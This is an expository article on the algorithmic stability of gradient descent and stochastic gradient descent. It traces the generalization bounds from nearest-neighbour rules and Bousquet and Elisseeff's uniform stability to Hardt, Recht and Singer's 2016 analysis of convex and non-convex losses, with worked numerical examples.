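# Algorithmic Stability of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks: Weak Convexity, Network Width and Generalization

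## Generalization and stable learning algorithms: the ideas up to 2002

A learning method is algorithmically stable if replacing one of its training examples barely changes what it learns. This matters because a stable method performs about as well on new data as on its training data. Between 1978 and 2002, statisticians worked out this link for fairly simple methods, such as nearest-neighbour classification and regularized regression. Since 2016, researchers have tried to extend it to neural networks, the layered functions with many adjustable weights behind most current machine learning, and to gradient descent, the procedure that trains them.

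### Training loss, test loss and the gap

A learning algorithm receives $n$ examples $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$, drawn independently from some unknown distribution, and returns a vector of weights $w$ that fixes a prediction rule. A loss function $\ell(w; z)$ measures how badly the rule does on example $z$, which might be a photograph together with its correct label. The training loss is the average over the examples in hand, and the test loss is the expected loss on a new one:

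$$L_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w; z_i), \qquad L(w) = \mathbb{E}_z\,[\ell(w; z)].$$

Much of the literature calls the training loss $L_S(w)$ the empirical risk and the test loss $L(w)$ the population risk. The generalization gap is $L(w) - L_S(w)$. We cannot compute the test loss exactly because the data distribution is unknown, but a bound on the gap lets us turn the measured training loss into a guarantee about new data.

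Suppose a coin toss $z$ is 1 or 0 with equal probability, an algorithm predicts it with a single number $w$, and the loss is $(w - z)^2$. If four tosses come out 1, 1, 1, 0, the training loss is lowest at their average, $w = 0.75$, where it equals 0.1875. The test loss at 0.75 is 0.3125, so the gap is 0.125. The best prediction is 0.5, with a test loss of 0.25. The excess risk, meaning the test loss minus the lowest test loss that any model in the class can reach, is therefore 0.0625. The average gap over all samples of four tosses is also 0.125, and for $n$ tosses it is $1/(2n)$.

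Gradient descent lowers the training loss step by step. From a starting point $w_0$ it repeats

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L_S(w_t),$$

where the gradient $\nabla L_S$ points in the direction of steepest increase and $\eta$ is the step size. After $T$ steps the product $\eta T$ is the training time. On the four tosses, with $w_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.25$, the first three steps reach 0.375, 0.5625 and about 0.656, on the way to 0.75. The test loss along this path is 0.266, then 0.254, then 0.274, and it climbs towards 0.3125 from there. Stopping after two steps beats running to the end. Part of that is luck, since the road from 0 to 0.75 happens to pass the right answer, but it does show that the number of steps can affect generalization even when nothing else changes.

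Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the gradient of the whole training loss with the gradient on one example, chosen at random at each step: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w_t; z_{i_t})$. Each step requires computing one gradient instead of $n$.

### Slope and curvature

Proofs about gradient descent need limits on how steep and how curved the loss is. A function $h$ is Lipschitz with constant $G$ if $|h(u) - h(v)| \le G\,\|u - v\|$ for all $u$ and $v$; in one variable, its slope never exceeds $G$ in size. It is smooth with constant $\beta$ if $\|\nabla h(u) - \nabla h(v)\| \le \beta\,\|u - v\|$ for all $u$ and $v$; in one variable, its second derivative lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. The logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the network's output times the correct label ($+1$ or $-1$), is a standard choice for classification and has $G = 1$ and $\beta = 1/4$. The squared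 loss $u^2$ has $\beta = 2$ but no finite $G$, because its slope grows without limit, and this complicates later proofs considerably.

A function is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangents. In one variable, this means the second derivative is never negative. In many variables, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Convexity means no eigenvalue is negative anywhere, and smoothness means none has an absolute value larger than $\beta$.

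Weak convexity relaxes this. A function $h$ is weakly convex with constant $\rho$ if no eigenvalue of its Hessian is below $-\rho$, or $\nabla^2 h(w) \succeq -\rho I$ (Richards and Rabbat, 2021, *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses*). When $\rho = 0$, the function is convex. Take $h(w) = w^2 + 2.1\cos w$, a bowl with a slight bump at the bottom. Its second derivative, $2 - 2.1\cos w$, ranges from $-0.1$ to $4.1$, so $\beta = 4.1$ but $\rho$ is only $0.1$. Adding $\frac{\rho}{2} w^2$, here $0.05\,w^2$, makes it convex.

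A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, even when it is convex in the network's output, because the weights multiply one another. A simple example is a network with two weights, output $uv$ and target 1, trained on the loss $\frac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2$. At $u = v = 0$ the Hessian has eigenvalues $1$ and $-1$, and the negative eigenvalue shows that the loss is not convex. At $u = v = 1$, where the network fits its target exactly, the eigenvalues are $2$ and $0$, so neither is negative.

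### The two-layer network

Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, write it in a form that covers the usual variants:

$$f_w(x) = \frac{1}{m^c}\sum_{k=1}^m a_k\,\sigma(\langle w_k, x\rangle), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le c \le 1.$$

Here $x$ is an input with $d$ coordinates, $w_k$ is the weight vector of neuron $k$, and $\sigma$ is the activation, a fixed nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent. The output weights $a_k$ are fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, so gradient descent trains only the $md$ weights of the first layer. Richards and Rabbat also study training both layers, which is harder because the two sets of weights interact.

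The exponent $c$ sets the network scaling. At random initial weights, the terms largely cancel and their sum is about $\sqrt{m}$ in size, so $c = 1/2$ keeps the output about the same size at any width. With $c = 1$, the mean-field scaling, the output is an average over neurons.

The scaling $c = 1/2$ is associated with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the network's gradients at initialization: $K(x, x') = \langle \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x), \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x') \rangle$. *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (Taheri and Thrampoulidis, 2023) uses the term "NTK regime" for the setting where the network behaves like its first-order approximation around $w_0$. This approximation is linear in the weights, so training it with a convex loss is a convex problem.

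### Why counting weights says little

The classical way to bound the gap is to measure the capacity of the whole class of rules that the algorithm could return. One such measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, using two labels. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) works through the example of straight lines in the plane, whose VC dimension is 3. The resulting bound on the gap in error rates grows roughly like the square root of the VC dimension over $n$, and it holds for every rule in the class at once. But a network with far more weights than examples may have the capacity to memorise its training data, as *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (Bernstein, 2023) points out. If it can fit any labels on $n$ points, its VC dimension is at least $n$, and the bound is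 about 1, which is uninformative because an error rate never exceeds 1. A sharper constant would not help, because the class contains rules that memorise the training data and fail on new data. A useful bound therefore has to depend on which rule the algorithm returns. Nagarajan and Kolter later strengthened this objection to capacity bounds for networks trained by gradient descent.

### Stability before it had a name

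Nearest-neighbour classification posed the same difficulty in the 1970s. The $k$-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new point by a vote among the $k$ closest training points, has infinite VC dimension. With $k = 1$, its training error is zero whenever the training points are distinct, because each is its own nearest neighbour, even if the rule does badly on other points.

Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied the leave-one-out error, which is the fraction of the $n$ examples that are misclassified when each is classified by the rule built from the other $n - 1$. They proved that, for any data distribution, the mean squared difference between this estimate and the true error rate is at most $A/n$, where $A$ depends only on $k$ and the number of classes.

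The reason is easiest to see in a lemma from Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*. The mean squared difference is at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + 6\,\mathbb{P}(\text{deleting one example changes the decision at a new point}).$$

Deleting an example can change the decision only if that example was among the $k$ nearest, which happens with probability $k/n$. This makes the bound $(1 + 6k)/n$. For $k = 1$ and 10,000 examples it is 0.0007, so the root-mean-square error is at most about 2.6 percentage points.

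Later that year, Devroye and Wagner's *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules* (1979) proved a similar inequality for every rule that ignores the order of its examples. It applied the inequality to rules in which all training points vote with weights given by a fixed function, often one that decreases with distance, and obtained a mean squared difference of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The probability on the right-hand side of these inequalities is a measure of stability, but Kearns and Ron only introduced the term hypothesis stability in 1999.

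### Uniform stability and the swapping argument

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, made a general method out of this. They compared several notions of stability and concentrated on the most demanding, uniform stability. In the form now usual, an algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for all data sets $S$ and $S'$ of $n$ examples that differ in a single example,

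$$\sup_z\; \mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S'); z)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The expectation is over any randomness in the algorithm, such as the order in which SGD picks examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff considered deterministic algorithms and removed an example rather than replacing it, which changes the constant by at most a factor of 2. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the theory to randomized algorithms.

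Uniform stability bounds the expected generalization gap. The proof below follows *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016), except that the paper defines the gap as training loss minus test loss, so its sign is reversed. Let $S' = (z_1', \dots, z_n')$ be a second sample, drawn independently of $S$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$.

Start with the test loss. The example $z_i'$ played no part in training on $S$, so it serves as a new example, and averaging over $i$ gives

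$$\mathbb{E}[L(A(S))] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S); z_i')\big].$$

Now the training loss, which is the average of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S); z_i)]$. The examples $z_i$ and $z_i'$ have the same distribution and are independent of everything else, so exchanging their names leaves every expectation as it was. The exchange turns $S$ into $S^{(i)}$ and $z_i$ into $z_i'$, hence

$$\mathbb{E}[L_S(A(S))] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}); z_i')\big].$$

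Subtracting one from the other,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(A(S)) - L_S(A(S))\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S); z_i') - \ell(A(S^{(i)}); z_i')\big].$$

Each term on the right compares, at the same point, two models whose training sets differ in one example. Under uniform stability, each term is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, so the expected gap is too.

Everything before that last step is an exact identity, and the coin example matches it. With four tosses, swapping one changes the loss only when the old and new tosses differ. This happens half the time, and the loss then changes by 0.25 on average, so the overall average change is 0.125, the gap computed earlier. The last step, taking the supremum, makes the bound loose. The worst case compares a sample of four 1s with a sample of three 1s and one 0, tested on the point 0, where the loss changes by $1 - 0.75^2 =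 0.4375$. For $n$ tosses, the uniform stability constant is $2/n - 1/n^2$, while the true gap is $1/(2n)$. The bound therefore has the right rate, but it is almost four times too large when $n$ is big. A later refinement, on-average model stability, replaces the worst case by an average over random data.

A small expected gap could still hide a large gap on an unlucky sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff dealt with this through McDiarmid's inequality, by which a quantity that depends on many independent variables, and only slightly on each, stays close to its mean. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, and removing an example changes it by at most $\varepsilon$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

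$$L(A(S)) \le L_S(A(S)) + 2\varepsilon + (4n\varepsilon + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Because of the factor $n\varepsilon$, the bound is tight only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/n$.

### Which algorithms had a proof of stability

The algorithms for which Bousquet and Elisseeff could prove this rate minimize the training loss plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the squared size of the solution. Support vector machines (without their usual constant term) and regularized least squares both have this form. Their predictions are linear in a set of features, with a kernel $k(x, x) \le \kappa^2$ limiting the features' size, and the loss is convex in the prediction with slope at most $s$. The theorem then gives

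$$\varepsilon \le \frac{s^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}.$$

The one-variable case shows where every factor comes from. The penalty $\lambda w^2$ makes the objective a bowl with curvature at least $2\lambda$. One example contributes a slope of at most $s\kappa/n$, so removing it moves the minimum by at most $s\kappa/(2\lambda n)$. Predictions then change by at most $\kappa$ times this distance, and the loss by at most $s$ times the change in prediction. The bound does not depend on the number of features, and Bousquet and Elisseeff stressed in an earlier conference paper, *Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Performance*, that such bounds hold even when the VC dimension is infinite.

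The formula can give weak guarantees. Take support vector regression with $s = \kappa = 1$, targets between 0 and 1, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. Then $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.005 and the expected gap at most 0.01. But the high-probability bound at $\delta = 0.05$ allows a gap of about 2.6, which is useless because always predicting 0 gives a loss of at most 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the bound is about 0.04, but a penalty that strong may prevent the model from fitting much at all. Bousquet and Elisseeff noted that their bound needs $\lambda$ well above $1/\sqrt{n}$ and left improving this dependence as an open problem. Later work gave much better bounds. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei, Jin and Ying, 2022) describes the high-probability bounds that now follow from uniform stability as almost optimal.

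In classification, if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the uniform stability constant can only be 0 or 1, because replacing a training example either never changes a predicted label or changes the loss somewhere by 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore defined a loss on the real-valued output whose sign gives the label. This loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the output times the correct label rises from 0 to a margin $\gamma$. If replacing a training example changes the output by at most $\varepsilon$, the algorithm has uniform stability $\varepsilon/\gamma$.

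The theory did not cover algorithms that minimize the training loss without a penalty. Bousquet and Elisseeff argued that a stable algorithm has to depart significantly from minimizing the training loss, because a minimizer's training loss is far too optimistic. This is a little too strong as a general claim. The average of the coin tosses minimizes the training loss and is stable, because the squared loss supplies the curvature that a penalty would otherwise provide. But when there are more weights than examples, the training loss is usually flat in some directions, and it does not determine where along them a minimizer lies.

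A neural network trained by gradient descent violates the conditions of the 2002 theorem in two ways. Its loss is not convex in the weights, and training stops after $T$ steps at a point that need not be a minimum. Hardt and colleagues noted that results in this earlier literature generally applied to the exact minimizer of a specific problem, and that it was not obvious how to get a bound for the approximate solution that stochastic gradient descent finds.

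## The 2016 result that networks trained in few steps generalize

Hardt and colleagues analysed the training procedure itself, so they did not need to know where training ends up. Their proof compares SGD runs on two datasets that differ in one example and bounds how far apart the two weight vectors can be after $T$ steps. If the weights are still close when training stops, the algorithm is stable, whether or not either run has reached a minimum.

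### Two runs that differ in one example

Let $S$ and $S'$ differ only in the $i$-th example. Both runs start from the same weights $w_0$ and draw the same index at every step. Let $w_t$ and $w_t'$ be their weights after $t$ steps, and let $\delta_t = \|w_t - w_t'\|$ be the distance between them, so $\delta_0 = 0$.

Sharing the random draws is a proof technique that does not weaken the result. Uniform stability compares the average loss of one run with the average loss of the other, and each average depends only on its own run. The proof can therefore pair the runs in whatever way gives the smallest distance between them.

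If the loss is Lipschitz with constant $G$, the two models' losses on any example $z$ differ by at most $G$ times the distance between their weights, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(w_T; z) - \ell(w_T'; z)| \le G\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_T].$$

It remains to bound the expected distance. At each step, the shared index is different from $i$ with probability $1 - 1/n$. Both runs then use the same example and apply the same map $w \mapsto w - \eta\nabla\ell(w; z)$. The distance can still change, because they compute the gradient at different points. Let $r$ be the expansiveness of the map, the largest factor by which one gradient step can multiply the distance between two weight vectors:

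$$r = \sup_{v \neq w} \frac{\|(v - \eta\nabla\ell(v; z)) - (w - \eta\nabla\ell(w; z))\|}{\|v - w\|}.$$

With probability $1/n$ the index is $i$, and the runs use different examples. Neither run moves by more than $\eta G$, so the distance grows by at most $2\eta G$. Putting the two possibilities together gives what Hardt and colleagues call the growth recursion:

$$\delta_{t+1} \le \begin{cases} r\,\delta_t & \text{if both runs use the same example,}\\ \min(r, 1)\,\delta_t + 2\eta_t G & \text{if they use different examples.}\end{cases}$$

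The factor $\min(r,1)$ covers maps that shrink distances. When $r < 1$, one can apply the same map to both weight vectors, which brings them closer, and then correct for the different gradient used in the second run. This correction is at most $2\eta_t G$.

### How far one step can spread two weight vectors

The value of $r$ depends on the curvature of the loss. For a twice-differentiable loss, the difference between the gradients at $v$ and $w$ is $\bar H (v - w)$, where $\bar H$ is the average of the Hessian along the segment between them. One gradient step therefore turns the difference $v - w$ into $(I - \eta \bar H)(v - w)$. Along a direction in which $\bar H$ has curvature $h$, the step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta h$.

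For a loss that is only smooth, $h$ can be anywhere between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. The worst case is $h = -\beta$, which gives

$$r \le 1 + \eta\beta.$$

For a convex loss, $h$ lies between 0 and $\beta$, so $|1 - \eta h|$ never exceeds 1 as long as $\eta \le 2/\beta$. Gradient steps of that size never push two points apart. Larger steps can. On $\frac{\beta}{2}w^2$, for example, a step of size $3/\beta$ sends $w$ to $-2w$ and doubles the distance between any two points.

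A loss is strongly convex with constant $\gamma' > 0$ if every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least $\gamma'$. For such a loss, $h$ lies between $\gamma'$ and $\beta$, and for $\eta \le 1/\beta$ each step shrinks distances, with $r \le 1 - \eta\gamma'$.

Hardt and colleagues prove these facts without second derivatives. In the convex case they use a standard inequality for smooth convex functions, which implies that the squared distance after a step is at most

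$$\|v - w\|^2 - \Big(\frac{2\eta}{\beta} - \eta^2\Big)\|\nabla h(v) - \nabla h(w)\|^2,$$

and the bracket is nonnegative exactly when $\eta \le 2/\beta$.

The two-weight network from the previous section, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2$, has a curvature of $-1$ at the origin along the direction $u = v$. With step size $\eta = 0.1$, the distance between two weight vectors near the origin that differ along this direction grows by a factor of about 1.1 per step. If they start 0.0001 apart, they are about 0.012 apart after 50 steps. The growth here depends only on the most negative curvature, a fact that later work on weak convexity would use.

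Convexity alone does not prevent spreading, because the argument also needs a finite $\beta$. The function $|w|$ is convex and has slope at most 1, but has a kink at 0. A step of size 0.1 sends the points $0.01$ and $-0.01$ to $-0.09$ and $0.09$, nine times as far apart. In *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020), Bassily, Feldman and colleagues proved that SGD and full gradient descent can be inherently less stable on such losses than on smooth ones, but are still stable enough to give useful bounds on the gap.

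### Convex losses

With $r = 1$, only the steps that use the differing example add to the distance. Averaging over the draw,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}] \le \mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + \frac{2\eta_t G}{n}.$$

Summing over $T$ steps and multiplying by $G$ gives the bound for convex losses:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \le \frac{2}{\beta}.$$

For a constant step size, the sum is the training time $\eta T$. With $n = 50{,}000$, $G = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, one pass over the data (50,000 steps) gives a bound of 0.02 on the expected gap. Fifty passes give 1.0, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. The formula does not include the number of weights, so the bound can hold for models large enough to memorise the data, provided $G$ and $\beta$ stay moderate.

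This bound on uniform stability cannot be improved, as a small example shows. Let the loss on example $i$ be $Gw$ in $S$ and $-Gw$ in $S'$, with a loss of zero on every other example. These losses are convex and smooth. Each time the two runs draw index $i$, they move $2\eta_t G$ further apart, and no other step brings them closer, so the expected distance between them is exactly $\frac{2G}{n}\sum\eta_t$. In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also proved the bound tight, up to a constant, using a loss that is quadratic near its minimum and linear further out. They remarked that practitioners do not commonly see generalization deteriorate as the number of steps grows, so the worst case may be a poor guide to ordinary data.

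Full gradient descent satisfies the same bound when the loss is convex. Both runs use all $n$ examples at every step, and the gradients of the two training losses differ by at most $2G/n$ at any given point. The distance between the runs therefore grows by at most $2\eta G/n$ at every step, whereas with stochastic gradient descent it grows by at most $2\eta G$ on one step in $n$.

A tight bound on uniform stability does not determine how large the generalization gap can be. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a lower bound on the gap of order $\sqrt{\eta T/n^{1.5}}$ for gradient descent on convex problems, while the best known upper bound is of order $\eta T/n$. At a training time of $\eta T = n$, the upper bound is of order 1 and the lower bound is of order $n^{-1/4}$, or about 0.07 for $n = 50{,}000$, ignoring constants. Long training can therefore cause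 overfitting even in convex problems, but it is not known how much.

### Strongly convex losses

When every shared step contracts distances, the recursion becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}] \le (1 - \eta\gamma')\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + \frac{2\eta G}{n}.$$

The contraction eventually cancels the additions. The right-hand side equals the old distance when that distance is $2G/(\gamma' n)$, and the expected distance never rises above this level. Therefore

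$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2G^2}{\gamma' n}$$

for any number of steps. Hardt and colleagues prove this for a constant step size of at most $1/\beta$. A strongly convex function has unbounded slope, so they confine the weights to a bounded region, projecting them back onto it after each step, and take $G$ to be the largest slope there. Projection onto a convex region never increases a distance, so the recursion survives it. For steps that shrink as $1/(\gamma' t)$ they obtain a bound of the same order in $n$.

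The 2016 bound nearly reproduces Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 result for regularized methods. Setting $\gamma' = 2\lambda$, the curvature of their penalty, gives $G^2/(\lambda n)$. This is twice the 2002 bound because the 2016 bound measures the effect of replacing an example instead of removing one. The slope of the penalty also counts towards $G$ in the 2016 bound. Unlike the 2002 bound, the 2016 bound holds at every step of training.

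Zhang and colleagues showed that the order $1/(\gamma' n)$ is also the best possible. They also pointed out that strong convexity is a restrictive assumption. The squared loss of a linear model on a single example is flat in every direction perpendicular to the input, so it is not strongly convex without a penalty. A large penalty, however, biases the solution away from a low training loss.

### Non-convex losses and the late encounter

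For a neural network, $r$ can be as large as $1 + \eta\beta$, and this factor applies at every step. With $\beta = 10$ and a constant $\eta = 0.01$, the factor is 1.1 per step, or about $10^{41}$ over 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues showed that exponential growth can actually occur on a smooth non-convex loss, using a quadratic with negative curvature. With constant steps, its stability constant is at least $e^{aT/2}/n^2$, where $a$ is proportional to the step size. The slope of this quadratic is unbounded. If the loss is also Lipschitz, the distance grows by at most $2\eta G$ per step, so exponential growth gives way to linear growth once the distance reaches about $2G/\beta$.

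Hardt and colleagues made the growth manageable by letting the step sizes shrink, with $\eta_t \le c/t$. From step $t$ to step $T$, the distance can then grow at most by the factor

$$\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\Big(1 + \frac{\beta c}{k}\Big) \le \exp\Big(\beta c\sum_{k=t+1}^T \frac{1}{k}\Big) \le \Big(\frac{T}{t}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

This is polynomial in $T$, but still large if $t$ is small. The remaining idea, which they call a burn-in, is that $t$ is usually not small. The two runs are identical until they first draw the differing example, and with $n$ examples to choose from, the probability that this happens within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$.

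The later the two runs first draw the differing example, the less they can separate, because the steps are shorter by then and fewer remain in which the distance can grow. With $c = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$, $G = 1$ and $T = 2{,}500{,}000$, runs that first draw it at step 10 separate by up to 0.02 at that step, and the remaining steps could multiply this distance by 250,000. If they first draw it at step 25,000, they separate by at most 0.000008, and the remaining steps multiply this by at most 100, so they end less than 0.001 apart.

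The proof picks a threshold $t_0$ and treats the two possibilities separately. If the runs draw the example by step $t_0$, the proof gives up on controlling the distance. The loss lies in $[0, 1]$, so the difference in loss is at most 1, and this case adds at most $t_0/n$ to the bound. Otherwise the distance is still zero at step $t_0$, and the recursion starts from there:

$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Big(1 + \frac{\beta c}{t}\Big)\Delta_t + \frac{2cG}{tn}, \qquad \Delta_{t_0} = 0,$$

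where $\Delta_t$ is the expected distance given that $\delta_{t_0} = 0$. Each new contribution $2cG/(tn)$ grows by at most $(T/t)^{\beta c}$ before the end. Summing the contributions gives $\Delta_T \le \frac{2G}{\beta(n-1)}(T/t_0)^{\beta c}$, with $n - 1$ instead of $n$ because the proof tracks the probability $1 - 1/n$ more carefully. Altogether,

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{t_0}{n} + \frac{2G^2}{\beta(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

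Raising $t_0$ increases the chance of an early encounter and lowers the growth after it. The sum is approximately smallest at $t_0 = (2cG^2)^{1/(\beta c+1)}\,T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}$, and this choice yields the theorem:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1 + 1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,(2cG^2)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}}\;T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}.$$

Up to constants, the bound is $T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}/n$. It tends to zero as $n$ grows, provided $T$ grows more slowly than $n^{1 + 1/(\beta c)}$. With $\beta c = 1$ the number of steps can grow almost as fast as $n^2$, and with $\beta c = 10$ only almost as fast as $n^{1.1}$. In both cases, the bound can tend to zero even with more than one pass over the data.

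The constant $c$ has a drastic effect on the numbers. Take $n = 50{,}000$, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set of small photographs, and 50 passes over it, so that $T = 2{,}500{,}000$. With $G = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, the theorem gives:

| $c$ | $\beta c$ | Power of $T$ | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.028 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
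| 0.3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 15 |

A loss in $[0, 1]$ can never have a gap above 1, so the bounds in the last two rows are vacuous. At $c = 0.1$ the best threshold is $t_0 \approx 707$, and the runs have about a 98.6% chance of reaching it without drawing the differing example. The early and late cases then add about 0.014 each to the bound. With $t_0 = 1$, which drops the delay argument, the bound would be about 10. At $c = 1$ the formula for $t_0$ gives about 700,000, far more than $n$. By then the runs have almost certainly drawn the example many times, so the delay no longer helps.

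The useful rows require very small steps. At $c = 0.1$, the step size falls to 0.000002 after one pass, and critics objected that this is too small for training real networks.

The delay argument does not apply to full gradient descent, which uses the differing example at the first step. Hardt and colleagues wrote that they could not prove any reasonable form of stability for it when the loss is non-convex, and that its trajectories might diverge exponentially fast. They added that only a lower bound could rule out a stable version.

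### Weight decay, clipping, dropout and averaging

Weight decay is one of several common training practices that change a constant in these bounds. It shrinks the weights at every step, replacing the update by $(1 - \eta\mu)w - \eta\nabla\ell(w; z)$, which is the same as adding a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. The penalty raises every curvature by $\mu$, so the expansion factor falls to at most $1 + \eta(\beta - \mu)$, and $\beta - \mu$ replaces $\beta$ in the theorems. In the example with $c = 1$, a decay rate of $\mu = 9$ would lower the bound from 15 to about 0.09, but that rate is enormous. A common setting such as $\mu = 0.0005$ leaves the bound at 15, so the theorem can hardly explain why ordinary weight decay helps.

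Gradient clipping limits the length of each gradient, which caps $G$. A referee for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, doubted whether clipped steps still satisfy the expansion bound $1 + \eta\beta$. The bound still holds if clipping scales long gradients down to a maximum length, because this projects them onto a ball, which never increases the distance between two gradients. It can fail if clipping instead drops examples whose gradients are too long, because the update then jumps at the cut-off, and two nearby weight vectors on either side of it can move far apart in a single step.

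Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step. Hardt and colleagues model it as a random operation that shortens every gradient, on average, to a fraction $s$ of its length, and replace $G$ by $sG$ in the bounds. The same referee found this argument too loose. If the two runs switch off different parts, dropout pushes their weights apart even when they use the same example. The runs can share their random choices, for the same reason they can share their indices, and this removes the problem. The referee also asked whether a step with dropout still obeys the expansion bound, and whether a constant $s$ is realistic.

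Returning the average of the iterates $w_1, \dots, w_T$ instead of the last iterate $w_T$ halves the convex bound to $\eta T G^2/n$ for a constant step size. This is because a separation that arises at step $k$ affects only the iterates from that step on, which is half of them on average.

### Adding the cost of incomplete training

A small gap is worth little if the training loss is high. For convex losses Hardt and colleagues could bound both, and so the test loss itself. Let $\bar w_T$ be the averaged iterate. Its expected test loss is at most its expected training loss plus $\varepsilon$, which gives

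$$\mathbb{E}[L(\bar w_T)] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\min_w L_S(w)\big] + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \varepsilon,$$

where the optimization error $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is how far the training loss still is, on average, above its minimum. The expected minimum of the training loss is never larger than the minimum of the test loss. The best model for the test loss has that same loss on the training set on average, and the minimizer of the training loss can only do better. So the two error terms together bound the expected excess risk.

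A classical result by Nemirovski and Yudin bounds the optimization error. If the starting point lies within distance $R$ of a minimizer, it is at most $\frac{R^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}$. The stability term is $\eta T G^2/n$. Longer training reduces the optimization error and increases the stability term, and the step size that balances them gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \varepsilon \le RG\sqrt{\frac{n + 2T}{nT}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{R\sqrt{n}}{G\sqrt{T(n + 2T)}}.$$

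For $T = n$, the bound is $RG\sqrt{3/n}$, and as $T$ grows it falls towards $RG\sqrt{2/n}$. The classical guarantee for a single pass, $RG/\sqrt{n}$, is better by a constant factor, but it does not apply once the algorithm reuses examples.

With $R = G = 1$ and $n = 50{,}000$, the new bound is 0.0077 for one pass and 0.0064 for 50 passes, against 0.0045 for the classical single pass. The prescribed step size falls from 0.0026 for one pass to 0.00006 for 50. The bound depends on training time, which is the number of steps times the step size. The longer run takes 50 times as many steps, but each is 41 times shorter, so its training time is 157 instead of 129. One ICML referee noted that the extra passes bring no theoretical benefit. Another suspected that the small steps were an artifact of the stability analysis and might defeat the purpose of making several passes, which is to lower the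 training loss.

The same trade-off favours SGD over full gradient descent. Gradient descent has an optimization error of order $1/T$ on smooth convex losses, so about $\sqrt{n}$ steps suffice for an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Each step computes $n$ gradients, for a total of about $n^{1.5}$, whereas SGD reaches the same order of excess risk with $n$ gradients.

For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues give no counterpart to this calculation, because they have no bound on the training loss that SGD reaches.

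### The experiments

The proof predicts that the distance between paired runs grows slowly and that the generalization gap grows with it. Hardt and colleagues tested this on four networks. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST; another convolutional network on CIFAR-10; AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, on ImageNet; and an LSTM, a recurrent network for sequences, to predict text from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English. To isolate the effect of training time, they used constant step sizes and turned off aids such as weight decay and dropout.

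In one set of runs, Hardt, Recht and Singer varied the step size and measured the gap between training and test error. Larger steps and longer training generally gave larger gaps. They described the gap as growing linearly with step size, but two ICML referees disputed this from the published plot for CIFAR-10. One noted that after 20 passes the gap roughly doubled as the step size rose fourfold, from 0.0008 to 0.0032, and grew less than proportionally after that. The other called the relationship sublinear. The gap's growth with step size fits the theory, but it is slower than the proportional growth that the convex bound allows.

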